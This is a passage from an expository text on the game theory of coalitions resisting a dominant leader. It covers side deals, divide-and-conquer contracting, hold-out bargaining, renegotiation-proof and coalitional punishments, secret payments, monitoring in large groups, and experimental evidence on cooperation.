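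Suppose a coalition has three pivotal members, who can share a total of 9 per period while they hold firm. The leader's offers vary, but each member will occasionally receive one worth 4 per period. These best offers add up to 12, so no division of the 9 can keep the coalition together if the members are patient enough. The leader never has to make all three offers at once. Each member could wait for its own offer of 4, and knows that another member might leave first.

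The members in this example can end the contest on their own. Often a member's departure only changes the odds. Let p₁ be the probability that the coalition stops the leader for good if the member holds firm, and p₀ the probability if the member takes the side deal. Suppose the contest is about to be decided and the member is so patient that b and the cost of fighting hardly matter. If the coalition wins, the member gets c either way, since it too is then free of the leader. If the leader wins, a loyal member gets s, and one that took the deal expects qr + (1 − q)s. The member holds firm if

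(p₁ − p₀)(c − s) ≥ (1 − p₀) · q(r − s).

The left-hand side is the value of the member's help in stopping the leader, and the right-hand side is the value of having a deal if the leader wins. Permanence raises both values because the winner's order lasts. The table gives the highest q at which the member holds firm when c = 3 and r = 5. It is illustrative and does not come from any of the published models.

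| Member's position | p₁ | p₀ | Highest q if s = 0 | Highest q if s = −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pivotal, in a coalition sure to succeed | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Pivotal, in an even contest | 0.5 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Important but not pivotal | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Minor, in a strong coalition | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Minor, in a weak coalition | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

When victory is permanent, a coalition member has more reason to resist the leader if its help substantially changes the odds and the coalition is likely to win with it. The member has more reason to side with the leader if the leader will probably win anyway and treats its clients much better than the opponents it defeats. A minor member of a weak coalition takes the deal if it thinks the leader is more than about 6 per cent likely to keep its word, however terrible defeat would be, because staying loyal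 would do so little to prevent that defeat.

A coalition that expects to win can also deter desertion by threatening to punish it. If the coalition could lower a deserter's payoff by 1 per period after victory, the minor member of the strong coalition would stay even if it fully trusted the leader. The same penalty would raise the weak coalition's limit only from about 0.04 to 0.07, because that coalition would probably never be able to impose it.

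The odds may also worsen while the members wait. Suppose the leader's growth lowers p₁ from 0.8 to 0.5 and p₀ from 0.4 to 0.3 for the important but not pivotal member. With s = 0, the highest q at which that member stays loyal falls from 0.40 to about 0.17. Patient members that expect this have a reason to confront the leader early, while they can still rely on one another. In Tingley's experiment, the declining player also confronts the rising player early.

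If new powers could challenge the leader later, its victory would be less permanent and the members would have less to fear from defeat. But the leader would have more reason to keep its promises to its allies, because it would still need them after winning, much as Wiseman's firms need each other to keep newcomers out.

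## Buying off members one at a time

The leader may need to win over several members. Each departure then lowers what the others can expect from staying, and the amount the leader must offer a member depends on what that member expects the rest to do.

### How each departure cheapens the next

Suppose a member's payoff per period, c, is 3 while all three belong to the coalition, 2 after one has left, and 1 if it is the only one remaining. The leader approaches A, B and C in that order, once each, and everyone sees what happens. It offers each a permanent payment that the member fully trusts (q = 1), and the three offers come so close together that only the payoffs afterwards matter.

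Members that look only at the current size of the coalition would accept 3, 2 and 1, for a total of 6. Members with foresight accept less. Suppose each member signed is worth 2.2 per period to the leader, and A has already signed. If B refuses, the leader will still gain by paying C the 2 it needs, leaving B on its own with 1. B therefore accepts 1, and so does C.

A is in a stronger position. If A refused, the leader would have to pay B 3 and then C 2, which is more than the 4.4 that B and C are worth to it. The leader would then give up and A would keep its 3, so A accepts nothing less than 3. The leader pays 5 in total, 1 less than it would pay short-sighted members.

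| Value of each signed member to the leader | A's price | B's price | C's price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | No deal | No deal | No deal | – |
| Between 2 and 2.5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Above 2.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

A leader that values the members more pays less for them. If it values each member at 2.8, it would gain by buying B and C for 5 even if A refused. A expects this, so it accepts 1.

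Departures also lower the cash price of buying off the members who remain. A member with δ = 0.9 that expects nothing after the leader wins needs 30, as before, to give up 3 per period. If staying would leave it alone with only 1 per period, it needs just 10. The price falls by two-thirds however patient the member is.

### Pivotal and non-pivotal members

When every member is pivotal, the first departure reduces c from 3 to 0 for everyone else. If the leader is willing to pay 3 for the last member if necessary, B expects C to sell, which would leave B with nothing, so B accepts almost any offer. A reasons the same way about B, so the leader wins for almost nothing.

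Even if C would never sell, A still accepts almost nothing, because B can sell for 3. A can hold out for 3 only if it expects both B and C to refuse any offer the leader is willing to make.

A non-pivotal member faces a different temptation, because it can take the leader's payment and still be protected by the coalition. Suppose protection is worth 4 per period, contributing costs 1, and any two of the three members can stop the leader. The first member to leave saves 1 and keeps the 4, so it might leave even without a payment. But its departure makes both of the others pivotal. If there is a chance x that one of them will then be bought off, leaving is worth 4(1 − x) plus the leader's payment, compared with 3 for staying in a coalition that would otherwise hold. The member therefore leaves if x is below 25 per cent without a payment, or below 50 per cent with a trusted payment of 1 per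 period.

A member that is not pivotal today has to judge how the coalition will fare if it leaves. If it expects a second member to accept a side deal soon afterwards, it should treat its own departure as decisive.

### Offers to everyone at once

The leader can also approach all the members at the same time. In the first example, suppose it offers each member slightly more than 1. It is an equilibrium for all to accept, since a member that refused would be on its own with 1, but it is also an equilibrium for all to refuse, since each then keeps 3. If the leader can steer the members towards accepting, it pays about 3 in total.

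If it can't, it can use a *divide-and-conquer* scheme, offering slightly more than 3 to A, 2 to B and 1 to C. A accepts regardless of what the others do. B knows A will accept, so slightly more than 2 is enough for B, and C, expecting both to accept, takes slightly more than 1. The total is about 6. A leader that had to offer everyone the same terms would need to pay slightly more than 3 each, or about 9 in total, to be sure of all three.

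*Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities* (Segal, 2003) examined what happens when a principal (here, the leader) may not steer agents (the members) towards its preferred equilibrium or may not offer them different contracts. If agents become more eager to sign as others sign, as they do here, both prohibitions reduce total trade. If they become less eager, the prohibitions have little or no effect. In the example, a leader that values each member at 2.5 would pay 3 or 6 for all three, but not 9. A coalition could therefore gain from a rule that members reject any terms not open to all of them, provided they can see one another's offers.

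A leader may treat members differently even when they are identical. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey, describes a result by the economist Eyal Winter in which the best scheme does this when agents' actions reinforce each other. The first agent gets enough to make acting worthwhile even if no one else acts, and each later agent gets just enough to make acting worthwhile given that those before it act.

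If the members differ, the leader has to choose whose price to pay in full. Suppose A, B and C receive 0.5, 1 and 1.5 per period for each member still in the coalition, counting themselves. The leader pays 1.5 + 2 + 1.5 = 5 if it ranks the least attached member first, and 4.5 + 2 + 0.5 = 7 if it ranks the most attached first. Chan (2025) derives the best ranking for a wide class of such games in *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*. For benefits that agents enjoy only as part of a network, the leader should rank first the agent with the lowest ratio of how much it values those benefits to how important it is to others. For a coalition, this suggests that the leader will make its most generous offer, relative to what the member has at stake, to a member that cares little for the coalition but on which the others rely heavily.

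Bargaining strength can also affect which member is approached first. Muenster and Reisinger study a principal that negotiates with two agents in turn. If a deal with one harms the other, the principal always starts with the stronger bargainer.

Offers that depend on what other members do can be far cheaper. Chan notes that a principal able to make such offers could easily take the agents' entire surplus in most of these models. In a 2007 model of vote buying, Ernesto Dal Bó showed how a promise to pay generously for a decisive vote can work. Suppose the leader needs two of the three members to leave, and each member gets 3 by staying in a working coalition. The leader promises each 4 per period if its departure turns out to be decisive, and 0.1 otherwise:

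- If neither of the others leaves, a member that leaves keeps the coalition's protection and collects 0.1.
- If one of the others leaves, its own departure is decisive and it gets 4 instead of 3.
- If both of the others leave, the coalition has already failed, and 0.1 is better than nothing.

Leaving is therefore best in every case. All three leave, so no single departure is decisive and the leader pays only 0.3. The members must still believe that the leader would have paid the 4, even though it never has to.

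Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, find that divide-and-conquer offers cannot arise in equilibrium when offers are private and an agent that receives an unexpected offer does not change its beliefs about what the others were offered.

### Patience buys time

In these examples, the leader saves partly because members accept offers that all of them would do better to refuse. *Contracts and Externalities* (Genicot and Ray, 2003) explicitly rules out such coordination failures. In its model, a single principal offers contracts to several agents, and an agent without a contract does better when more of the others also have none. The principal can still buy the agents cheaply, even though they never lose merely because each wrongly expects the rest to accept.

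If the principal can approach each agent only once, the game has a unique equilibrium with two phases. First, the principal makes simultaneous offers to several agents, on good terms that vary by agent. It must then approach the rest one at a time, and the value of its offers drops abruptly to near the lowest payoff that any free agent could ever have.

The three-member example shows how such a drop can occur. A gets 3 because it can stop the whole purchase by refusing, while B and C get 1 each because they cannot stop it once A has signed. A member that expects the coalition to break up therefore does much better by selling before the break-up is certain, so members have a reason to compete for the early offers.

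If the principal can instead approach the same agent repeatedly, there are many equilibria. In some of them, the agents delay the principal by basing their responses to its offers on what has happened before. But they always give in after a finite time.

The longest possible delay grows without limit as δ approaches 1, but the agents' normalised payoff stays below what they would get if they all remained free forever, by an amount that does not shrink to zero. This is possible because more patient agents also care more about what happens after the delay. Suppose members get 3 per period while they hold out and 1 afterwards, and can hold out until the remaining periods carry half of the total discounted weight. The figures below are illustrative and do not come from Genicot and Ray's model.

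| δ | Length of the delay | Normalised payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | About 7 periods | About 2 |
| 0.99 | About 69 periods | About 2 |
| 0.999 | About 693 periods | About 2 |

The most patient coalition in the table lasts a hundred times as long as the least patient one, but its members value the outcome no more highly. In the model, patience delays the coalition's collapse but does not restore its members' independence. Ray's annotated list of his papers, *Credit and Insurance*, describes the version published in 2006 as showing that agents cannot resist the principal's "invasion" and keep their best payoff.

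An actual coalition might gain much more from a delay of 69 years than from one of 7, because the leader could collapse in the meantime. If the leader had a 2 per cent chance of collapsing each year, the coalition would have about a 13 per cent chance of outlasting it over 7 years and a 75 per cent chance over 69. Members that expected this would bargain differently from the start, so the delays in the table would no longer apply exactly. Still, patience is more useful against a leader whose power may be temporary than against one that will keep returning with offers.

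The agents in this model also receive contracts, whereas a coalition member may have only the leader's promise. If members doubt that promise, a coalition that would break up under enforceable contracts can survive. Doubt protects the coalition less when a member expects the others to leave, because that member then has little to lose by accepting a doubtful promise.

### When it pays to hold out

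In the first example, the last member to sell gets the least, but it can get the most if it can set its own price. *Collective hold-up* (Iaryczower and Oliveros, 2023) studies a principal that needs the support of only some of a group of agents. In each period, the principal meets one agent at random, and either of them may propose the terms. Once enough agents have signed, the principal and the agents receive payoffs from the completed project.

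Suppose a principal needs two of three agents to sign. Once two have signed, the principal receives a one-off payoff of 6 and each agent receives a one-off payoff of 1. The agents always set the terms. After one has signed, the next can demand the principal's entire gain. The principal foresees this and will pay nothing for the first signature. Each agent therefore prefers to sign second and waits for another to go first.

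In the equilibrium where all agents use the same strategy, an agent that meets the principal signs with probability (1 − δ)/(2δ). The first signature takes an average of 2 periods when δ = 0.5, 18 when δ = 0.9 and 198 when δ = 0.99. Waiting gives the agents no higher expected payoff than giving the first signature away immediately, because the delay offsets everything they hoped to gain from the principal.

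Most members of a coalition do not want the leader to succeed, so it matters whether these payoffs are positive or negative. In *Collective Hold-Up*, a longer working-paper version, Iaryczower and Oliveros (2022) allow completion to harm agents that have not signed, which makes holding out riskier. In the three-agent example with δ = 0.9, the average wait falls from 18 periods to 3 if an agent that has not signed loses 4 on completion. If it loses 5, nobody waits. A leader that treats its defeated opponents harshly can therefore make members compete to sell early rather than last.

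Iaryczower and Oliveros find that negotiations break down when even those that sign gain nothing from completion beyond their payment. The first signer would get nothing from the principal or the project, so it has no reason to sign. A coalition may therefore be safer if its members expect to suffer under the leader's rule even if they become its clients.

These results depend on who sets the terms. If the principal always makes the offers, every meeting leads to an agreement. If both sides have some bargaining power, the agents delay the early deals, and each deal takes longer to reach than the last until the remaining ones follow without delay. During the slow phase, the coalition could look stable to an outside observer even when one more departure would bring it down.

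Iaryczower and Oliveros exclude schemes that treat identical agents differently, and such schemes are the leader's main way to avoid a hold-out. The leader might also set a deadline. Galasso's *Coordination and bargaining power in contracting with externalities* (2008) extends Genicot and Ray's model by letting agents make offers too. When agents are patient enough, the principal would rather bargain for a limited number of rounds and make the last offer than make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

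### Outbidding the leader

So far, only the leader has made offers. Now suppose that in the first example, where each member is worth 2.2 to the leader, members can also make binding counter-offers to a wavering partner.

If A has left, B and C get 2 each. C would get only 1 if B left too, so it would pay B up to 1 per period to stay. The leader must now pay B 3 instead of 1. The leader can then buy C for 1, since C has no partners left to bid for it. Together B and C cost 4 and are worth 4.4, a gain of 0.4. The most the leader could pay A is 2.2 + 0.4 = 2.6, but A already gets 3, so the leader gives up at the first step and nobody has to pay A extra.

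With counter-offers, the leader succeeds in this example only if each member is worth more than 3 to it, rather than more than 2. Above 3, the three members are also worth more to the leader than the coalition is worth to them. Iaryczower and Oliveros (2017), in *Competing for Loyalty*, reach a related conclusion for two rival principals that seek the support of a group's members one at a time. Competition makes the members better off if a principal's success harms those that have not committed to either side, and worse off if that success benefits them. A leader whose victory threatens everyone outside its camp fits the first case, so its opponents should welcome a rival bidder.

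The bidding is harder to organise in a larger coalition. When a departure would hurt several members, each would prefer that another member pay to prevent it. A single wealthy partner can solve this by making all the counter-offers, but the others then depend on it. A coalition that rewards threats to leave gives its members a reason to invite offers from the leader, and the coalition may not have enough to match them all. B must also trust C to keep paying the subsidy, which is easier while the contest lasts and C still needs B.

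The coalition can instead improve the position of an isolated member. If fortifications or a separate source of supplies guaranteed such a member 2 per period instead of 1, B and C would each demand 2. The leader's bill would rise from 5 to 7, and since all three members are worth only 6.6 to the leader, it would give up without any counter-offers. Bloch and Gomes, in *Contracting with externalities and outside options*, identify the same weakness more generally. The equilibria they study are efficient when players' outside options do not depend on what others do and the players avoid coordination failures. When the outside options do depend on others, every equilibrium may be inefficient. A member that can hold out alone for longer therefore protects its partners too, because the leader can no longer buy them for what a member with no alternative would accept.

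## Punishing a defector, and deals made in secret

A coalition can also try to deter defection by punishing it. Under grim trigger, the punishment is to dissolve the coalition, which is the outcome the leader paid the defector to bring about. Cheikbossian objected that the members would rather forgive a defection than carry out this punishment. A member that expects forgiveness can therefore take the leader's money and come back.

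### Punishments that nobody wants to cancel

Farrell and Maskin's test, which Penance-p passes, has a weak and a strong form. *Renegotiation in Repeated Games with Side-Payments* (Baliga and Evans, 2000) uses both. An agreement is *weakly renegotiation-proof* if the players would never all prefer to switch to another part of the same agreement. It is *strongly renegotiation-proof* if they would also never all prefer to switch to a different agreement that passes the weak test. Grim trigger fails even the weak test, because the members would all rather return to cooperation than carry out the punishment. The leader would like the punishment to go ahead, but it has no say in what the members agree among themselves.

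The punishments in the usual proof of the folk theorem often have the same defect. A review of van Damme's *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1989) points out another oddity in them, which is that a player punishes a defector only because the defector would otherwise punish that player for failing to.

A punishment is safer from renegotiation if it leaves somebody better off. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*, give a general theorem on cooperation when punishments may not harm both players. Suppose a coalition has two members with the payoffs in the table. After a defection, the defector contributes alone for one period while its partner contributes nothing, and then both contribute again. The defector gets 0 in that period and the partner gets 3, so the partner has no wish to forgive. This deters defection if δ is at least 1/2,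 the same threshold as for grim trigger. (Cheikbossian's Penance-p is a version for larger groups.)

This kind of penance is dangerous against a leader, however. The punisher's payoff of 3 includes a payment from the leader, and the defence fails for a second period while the defector makes amends.

Fines look more suitable because money can move from the defector to its partners while everyone keeps contributing, but they must be backed by another punishment. Suppose the two members always contributed and punished defections only with fines. Either member could then get at least 3 in every period by never contributing and never paying. The agreement would have to give each at least 3, or 6 in total, but two contributing members produce only 4. In the agreements that Baliga and Evans construct, a defector therefore typically faces a spell of unfavourable treatment as well as a fine.

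They prove that a strongly renegotiation-proof agreement exists if the two players are patient and wealthy enough, and that all such agreements become nearly efficient as δ approaches 1. Their proof relies on a theorem by Farrell and Maskin. The original proof of that theorem contained a mistake, which Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019) corrected in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"* by assuming slightly stronger conditions.

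Baliga and Evans assume that each player is wealthy enough to pay, in every period, more than three times the largest payoff in the underlying game. This assumption may fail for a coalition at war, since a member that sold out because it was close to bankruptcy could not pay such a fine. They also consider the objection that a player might refuse a heavy fine out of resentment, even if refusing left it worse off. They answer that the resulting asymmetry is arguably fair if the player broke an agreement it had entered voluntarily, and in any case they assume that players maximise their own payoffs.

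Baliga and Evans consider only two players because some players in a larger game could renegotiate without the rest. A side deal raises a similar difficulty, since the leader and one member act together while the other members take no part.

### A side deal as a joint deviation

The grim-trigger argument treats defection as one member's choice. Ali and Liu (2026), in *Coalitions in Repeated Games*, instead allow any group of players to deviate together, which fits a side deal better. (They call such a group a coalition; "group" avoids confusion with the coalition against the leader.)

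A plan prescribes what everyone does in each period. A group can depart from the plan for one period if every member expects to gain, taking later play into account. Its members can agree on what they do in that period but cannot commit to later actions. Everyone sees which group departed, and the plan can prescribe a response. A plan is a *perfect coalitional equilibrium* if no group can gain by departing in this way at any point, including during a punishment.

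In Ali and Liu's first example, Ann, Bella and Carol decide each month which two of them will share a room. Ann and Bella share at first. Bella gets 2 from this arrangement but would get 3 with Carol, and Carol would rather live with Bella than alone, so both would gain this month by moving in together. If they do, Ann and Carol share from the next month on. This suits Carol, because Ann is her favourite roommate, but it leaves Bella alone. Bella would get 3 for one month and 1 in every later month, instead of 2 every month, so she refuses Carol if the discount factor δ is at least 1/2. Carol would still like to deviate, but she cannot move in with Bella unless Bella agrees.

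The general method is to name one member of every possible group as its scapegoat. If the group deviates, the other players punish the scapegoat as if it had acted alone and don't punish its partners. The scapegoat therefore refuses to take part, and the deviation never happens. Ali and Liu prove that, unless some players have perfectly aligned interests, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each of them more than its minmax payoff. This is essentially the folk theorem with deviations by groups allowed as well as by individuals.

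The companion note *On Conservative Stable Standard of Behavior and Perfect Coalitional Equilibrium* (2026) shows that the plan needs only one punishment per player, rather than a separate one for every group. With a leader and three members, the plan needs four punishments, even though the players can form eleven groups of two or more.

A coalition can therefore deter a side deal by making it unattractive to the member. It does not need to hurt the leader, which may be too strong to punish.

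The definition arguably gives deviating groups too much power, since the partners in a deal might cheat each other. Ali and Liu also study a version in which a group can make only deals that no smaller group within it would want to break. With very patient players, both versions allow the same payoffs.

### Why grim trigger fails this test

Ali and Liu apply their test to a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. A lone defector gets 3, and its partner loses 1. Grim trigger is a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the repeated game if δ is at least 1/3, but it is not a perfect coalitional equilibrium at any δ.

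The failure comes during the punishment, when both players are supposed to defect forever for a payoff of 0. They could instead agree to cooperate for one period, collect 2 each, and then go back to defecting. That one period is already an improvement, so they don't need to forgive each other permanently, as they would in a renegotiation. In the three-member table, all three could likewise contribute for one period during the punishment and get 2 instead of 1.

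Any plan that always treats identical players identically has this problem. Suppose the best payoff that equal treatment allows is v̂ and the worst payoff that the plan ever gives is v. At that worst point, the players could jointly switch to the best arrangement for one period. To prevent this, the plan must satisfy

v ≥ (1 − δ)v̂ + δv,

which means that v is at least v̂. The players must therefore always get v̂, whatever they have done before, and nothing is left to punish them with.

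Unequal punishments avoid the problem. If a defector must cooperate alone for one period while its partner defects, the partner gets 3 and won't agree to end the punishment early. The partner can also be the scapegoat for any joint departure during that period. With these payoffs, the plan passes Ali and Liu's test if δ is at least 1/3, so players don't have to be more patient than they do with grim trigger under the weaker test.

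### Players who cannot be separated

Scapegoats work only if one player can suffer while its partner does not. Two players have *equivalent utilities* if one player's payoff is always a positive multiple of the other's, plus a constant, so whatever hurts one also hurts the other.

Suppose two players each get 1 if they make the right pair of choices and 0 otherwise. If they can deviate together, they can switch to the right choices in any period. The same inequality as before, with v̂ = 1, then implies that every perfect coalitional equilibrium gives each of them at least 1. In Fudenberg and Maskin's example with three players who always receive the same payoff, group deviations raise the guaranteed average payoff from 1/4 to 1.

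In general, players with equivalent utilities can secure at least what they would get if a single decision-maker chose for all of them, however patient they are. This helps the coalition if these players are coalition members, but helps the leader if they are the leader and a member, such as a client government whose income is a fixed share of the leader's. Copies of an AI system that shared a utility function would also have equivalent utilities.

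Perfect alignment is easily broken, though. Ali and Liu change one outcome in the two-player example so that one player gains a tiny amount and the other loses as much. Patient players can then sustain payoffs close to 0, because a plan can punish one player without punishing the other.

### A leader and two suppliers

Side deals usually involve money, which lets the leader and the member share the gains. Ali and Liu find that whether this binds the two together depends on whether outsiders can see the payments.

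In their example, a firm buys up to 10 units of a good each period from two suppliers. Each unit is worth 1 to the firm and costs nothing to produce, and either supplier could provide all 10. The firm represents the leader, and the suppliers represent coalition members trying to keep some of the value. They cannot do so in a single round, because if supplier 2 received anything, the firm and supplier 1 could exclude it and divide its share, and the firm and supplier 2 could do the same to supplier 1. The only stable division gives the firm 10 and the suppliers nothing.

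Suppose δ = 2/3 and the three agree to divide each period's value as 4 for the firm and 3 for each supplier. If all payments are public, the following plan protects the agreement. If the firm makes a separate deal with one supplier and keeps 4 or more that period, all three switch permanently to the division in which the firm gets everything. If it keeps less than 4, they return to the original division in the next period.

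A supplier that accepts a deal of the first kind gets at most 6 now and nothing later. This is worth at most (1/3) × 6 = 2 per period, less than the 3 it already has. In a deal of the second kind, the firm loses money now and gains nothing later. So either the supplier or the firm always refuses. The table gives the normalised values of some possible deals between the firm and one supplier.

| Deal | Value to the firm | Value to the supplier |
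|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Public, firm keeps 4 of the 10 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Public, firm keeps 3 of the 10 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| Secret, firm keeps none of the 10 | 6.7 | 3.3 |

The punishment in this plan rewards the firm and ruins the loyal supplier along with the disloyal one. The suppliers still cannot end it, because they produce no value without the firm, and the firm would never agree to go back to 4. Grim trigger failed because the players it hurt could end it themselves.

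### When the payments are secret

Now suppose the other supplier can see that a deal has taken place but not its terms. The response then has to be the same for every deal, however much the firm kept. If every deal leads to the division in which the firm gets everything, the firm can hand the entire 10 to its partner in the deal today. That supplier's 10 is worth about 3.3 per period, and the firm's later income is worth about 6.7, so both do better than under the agreement.

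No other plan would work either. Let w be the lowest total per period that the firm and supplier 1 could receive together in any equilibrium. They can always produce 10 together in the current period, and they receive at least w per period afterward. Secret payments let them divide any joint gain so that both benefit, so w ≥ (1 − δ)10 + δw, which means w is at least 10. The same holds for the firm and supplier 2. Only 10 is available to divide among all three, so each supplier gets nothing.

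This holds at every value of δ. Secret payments make the two partners behave as if they had the same interests, much like the players with equivalent utilities above. Ali and Liu prove more generally that any group able to make secret payments receives, in total, at least what it could guarantee itself as a single player.

Patience gives the suppliers no protection. A more patient supplier demands much more cash, but a more patient firm also values its future monopoly more and will pay more to get it. Under the plan that responds to every deal in the same way, the supplier accepts only if the firm pays it more than 3/(1 − δ), as in the grim-trigger calculation, and the firm will pay up to 6/(1 − δ). At δ = 2/3, any payment between 9 and 18 satisfies both. At δ = 0.99, the range is 300 to 600.

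Ali and Liu's result depends on payments having no upper limit. If the firm could never pay more than the 10 it receives that period, a supplier with δ of 0.7 or more would refuse every secret deal under the same plan. A leader with large reserves or good credit is therefore much more dangerous than one that pays bribes from current income. The result also assumes that money is worth as much to the recipient as it costs the payer. If secret payments lose much of their value, for example through laundering, the partners may be unable to share the gain so that both benefit.

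The firm also needs only one supplier. If each could provide just 5 units, the firm and one supplier could produce only 5 together, less than the 7 they already receive under the agreement. Neither supplier could then gain by dealing separately with the firm, in public or in secret, so the agreement would hold at every δ. In a coalition, secret deals with single members are most dangerous when each member is pivotal. If the leader needs several members to leave, it may have to include them in one secret deal, which is harder to hide.

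Ali and Liu's main application is a labour market in which firms compete for workers. If wages are private, even patient workers earn only about what the last worker hired adds to output. Public wages let patient workers hold out for more, because a worker who accepts a poaching offer would lower everyone's future wages, including their own. But firms can also use public wages to enforce an agreement to keep pay low. Transparency helps whichever side's members would otherwise undercut one another, so a coalition gains from it only if its members would use the information to stay together.

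Secret payments can also hurt a leader's clients after it wins. Ali and Liu note that their result agrees with work by Daniel Barron and Yingni Guo, who modelled how side payments disrupt collective punishment. Clients hoping to protect one another from a dishonest leader would face the same difficulty as the suppliers.

### Why secrecy can also help the coalition

In Miklós-Thal and Shaffer's model, private offers prevent the leader from using a divide-and-conquer scheme. Different things are kept secret in this model and in Ali and Liu's, so the two results only seem to conflict.

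In the earlier scheme, the leader offers A, B and C slightly more than 3, 2 and 1, and B accepts because it can see that A's offer is too good to refuse. If the offers are private, B cannot see this. And if A, B and C all expect one another to accept anyway, A would accept slightly more than the 1 it would get on its own, so the leader has no reason to make A the offer of more than 3 that the scheme depended on.

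The leader in this case wants its offers to be visible because it relies on members' fear that the others will leave. In Ali and Liu's example, it is the coalition that wants the offers to be visible, since how it punishes a deal depends on the deal's terms. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer study a single round, so secrecy has no later punishment to disrupt and doesn't hurt the coalition.

Some danger remains in a single round even when offers are private. If each member expects the others to leave, all three might still accept slightly more than 1. A leader that could choose what to reveal might announce that a member had left but hide the payment. Announcing the departure would let the leader win over the remaining members for less, and hiding the payment would make it harder to punish the member that left.

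### Larger coalitions and unreliable information

The suppliers at least know who made a deal. In a large coalition, members may not know who has defected, or whether a bad result was an accident. In *Repeated Games with Many Players*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) study how much patience and information a group of N players needs when each player's actions sometimes go wrong independently of the others'.

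They measure the available information by its *channel capacity*, C, which is the most that the public signal could be expected to reduce uncertainty about what happened to each player individually. A signal with only two values, "the embargo held" and "the embargo leaked", has a capacity of at most one bit, however many members there are. If the signal includes a separate report on each member, its capacity grows with N.

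Their first theorem limits how much temptation an agreement can overcome. In any equilibrium, the amount that players could gain on average in a single round by departing from their prescribed behaviour is at most a constant times

√(δ/(1 − δ) × C/N).

The constant depends on the amount of noise and the range of payoffs. If C stays fixed while the coalition grows from 10 members to 100, the ratio δ/(1 − δ) must rise tenfold to keep this limit the same. A coalition whose members had δ = 0.9 would need δ of about 0.99, or it could collect ten times as much information.

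Random audits make nearly the best use of limited information. If the coalition checks each member with some fixed probability in every period and publishes the results, the patience it needs, measured by 1/(1 − δ), grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of N. A coalition enforcing an embargo would therefore do better to inspect a random sample of members' shipments than to watch only the total volume of goods reaching the leader.

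Collective punishment performs far worse. Suppose 100 members each have a 10 per cent chance of failing by accident, and the coalition punishes everyone if fewer than 90 succeed. Even if nobody cheats, the members are punished about 42 per cent of the time, and one member's result decides whether the total falls short in only about 13 per cent of cases. With 10,000 members and a threshold of 9,000, accidents still trigger the punishment nearly half the time, but one member's result decides the outcome in only about 1.3 per cent of cases. The coalition could lower the threshold to avoid accidental punishments, but one member's conduct would then matter even less often, so the punishment would have to be enormous.

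Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that collective punishment can deter cheating only if 1/(1 − δ) is exponentially large in the number of players. This holds even if everyone can observe each player's result perfectly. By contrast, Cheikbossian finds that grim trigger becomes easier to sustain as a group grows, but assumes that members recognise every defection without error. Without noise, a single yes-or-no signal is enough for a group of any size, because each player knows that its own defection would change the signal.

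Real organisations of this size seem to punish individuals. Sugaya and Wolitzky's example is the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a legal cartel with more than 7,000 producers and over 90 per cent of Canadian production. It monitors members' sales, and rule-breakers risk being searched, being fined, having their syrup impounded and eventually losing their farms. Producers do not seem to fear that cheating would start a price war.

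A large coalition can monitor less if only a few of its members face serious temptation. Sugaya and Wolitzky describe a market with one seller, who may be tempted to cut quality, and many buyers with no reason to cheat, so information about the seller alone is enough to sustain good behaviour. Likewise, a coalition of fifty with three pivotal members might monitor mainly those three, since the leader is most likely to approach them.

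However, the theorems assume a fixed range of payoffs, so they do not cover a leader that can keep raising its bribes. They also assume that players deviate only one at a time.

### When the deal decides the contest

In Ali and Liu's model, past play changes what the players expect of each other but not what they can do, so the firm gets no stronger however many separate deals it makes. If a deal leaves the firm with less than 4, the plan for public payments can therefore stay the same, because the suppliers can still return to the old agreement in the next period.

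They could not do so if the deal gave the firm permanent control of the market. Suppose any separate deal lets the firm take the full 10 in every later period, whatever anyone else does. The firm could then openly give a supplier the entire 10 today. With δ = 2/3, the deal would again be worth about 6.7 to the firm and 3.3 to the supplier, as in the secret case. Seeing the terms would no longer help the other supplier, because it could not respond to them.

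If a single defection can give the leader a permanent victory, the coalition has to penalize a defector by the time it leaves. Each member might deposit gold or other assets with its partners and forfeit them by leaving. In the example, the firm and a supplier receive 10 per period between them by dealing separately instead of 7, a gain of 3. At δ = 2/3, this gain is worth 9 today, so a deposit of 9 would cancel it. At δ = 0.99, the deposit would have to be 300, or a hundred periods of the supplier's normal income. The partners would also have to keep the deposit out of the victorious leader's reach, and members would have to trust them to return it if the coalition won.

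## Evidence from laboratory experiments and past coalitions

The clearest evidence about patience comes from the laboratory, where an experimenter can set a player's effective δ by choosing the chance that the game continues after each round. Researchers can't set a government's δ or measure it reliably. History is more useful for studying side deals, including what leaders offered, how long they paid, and what stopped members from accepting.

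### How far a longer future raises cooperation

*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, a survey by Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016; final version 2018), pooled data from 15 papers on the Prisoner's Dilemma, with 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. In the repeated games, a random draw after each round decided whether the same pair would play another round. Everyone played at least seven games, usually with a new partner each time.

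Dal Bó and Fréchette used these data to estimate how often players would cooperate in the first round of a game with the payoffs from a well-known 1978 experiment.

| Chance of another round | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 0.895 | 62% | 69% | 81% |

A longer future raises cooperation by only about 13 percentage points among first-time players, but by 61 points among people who have played fourteen games. A government facing a would-be hegemon is probably closer to a first-time player, since few governments face even two such contests. It may learn from advisers and histories, but the large effects in the last column probably still overstate how much patience alone would help a coalition.

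Players cooperate more when δ is high enough for grim trigger to sustain cooperation, but many still do not cooperate. By the seventh game, 49 per cent cooperated in the first round when δ met this threshold, compared with 14 per cent when it did not. Cooperation also varied widely among experiments above the threshold. In one with δ = 0.875, 86 per cent cooperated, but in two others with the same δ and less favourable payoffs, only about a third did.

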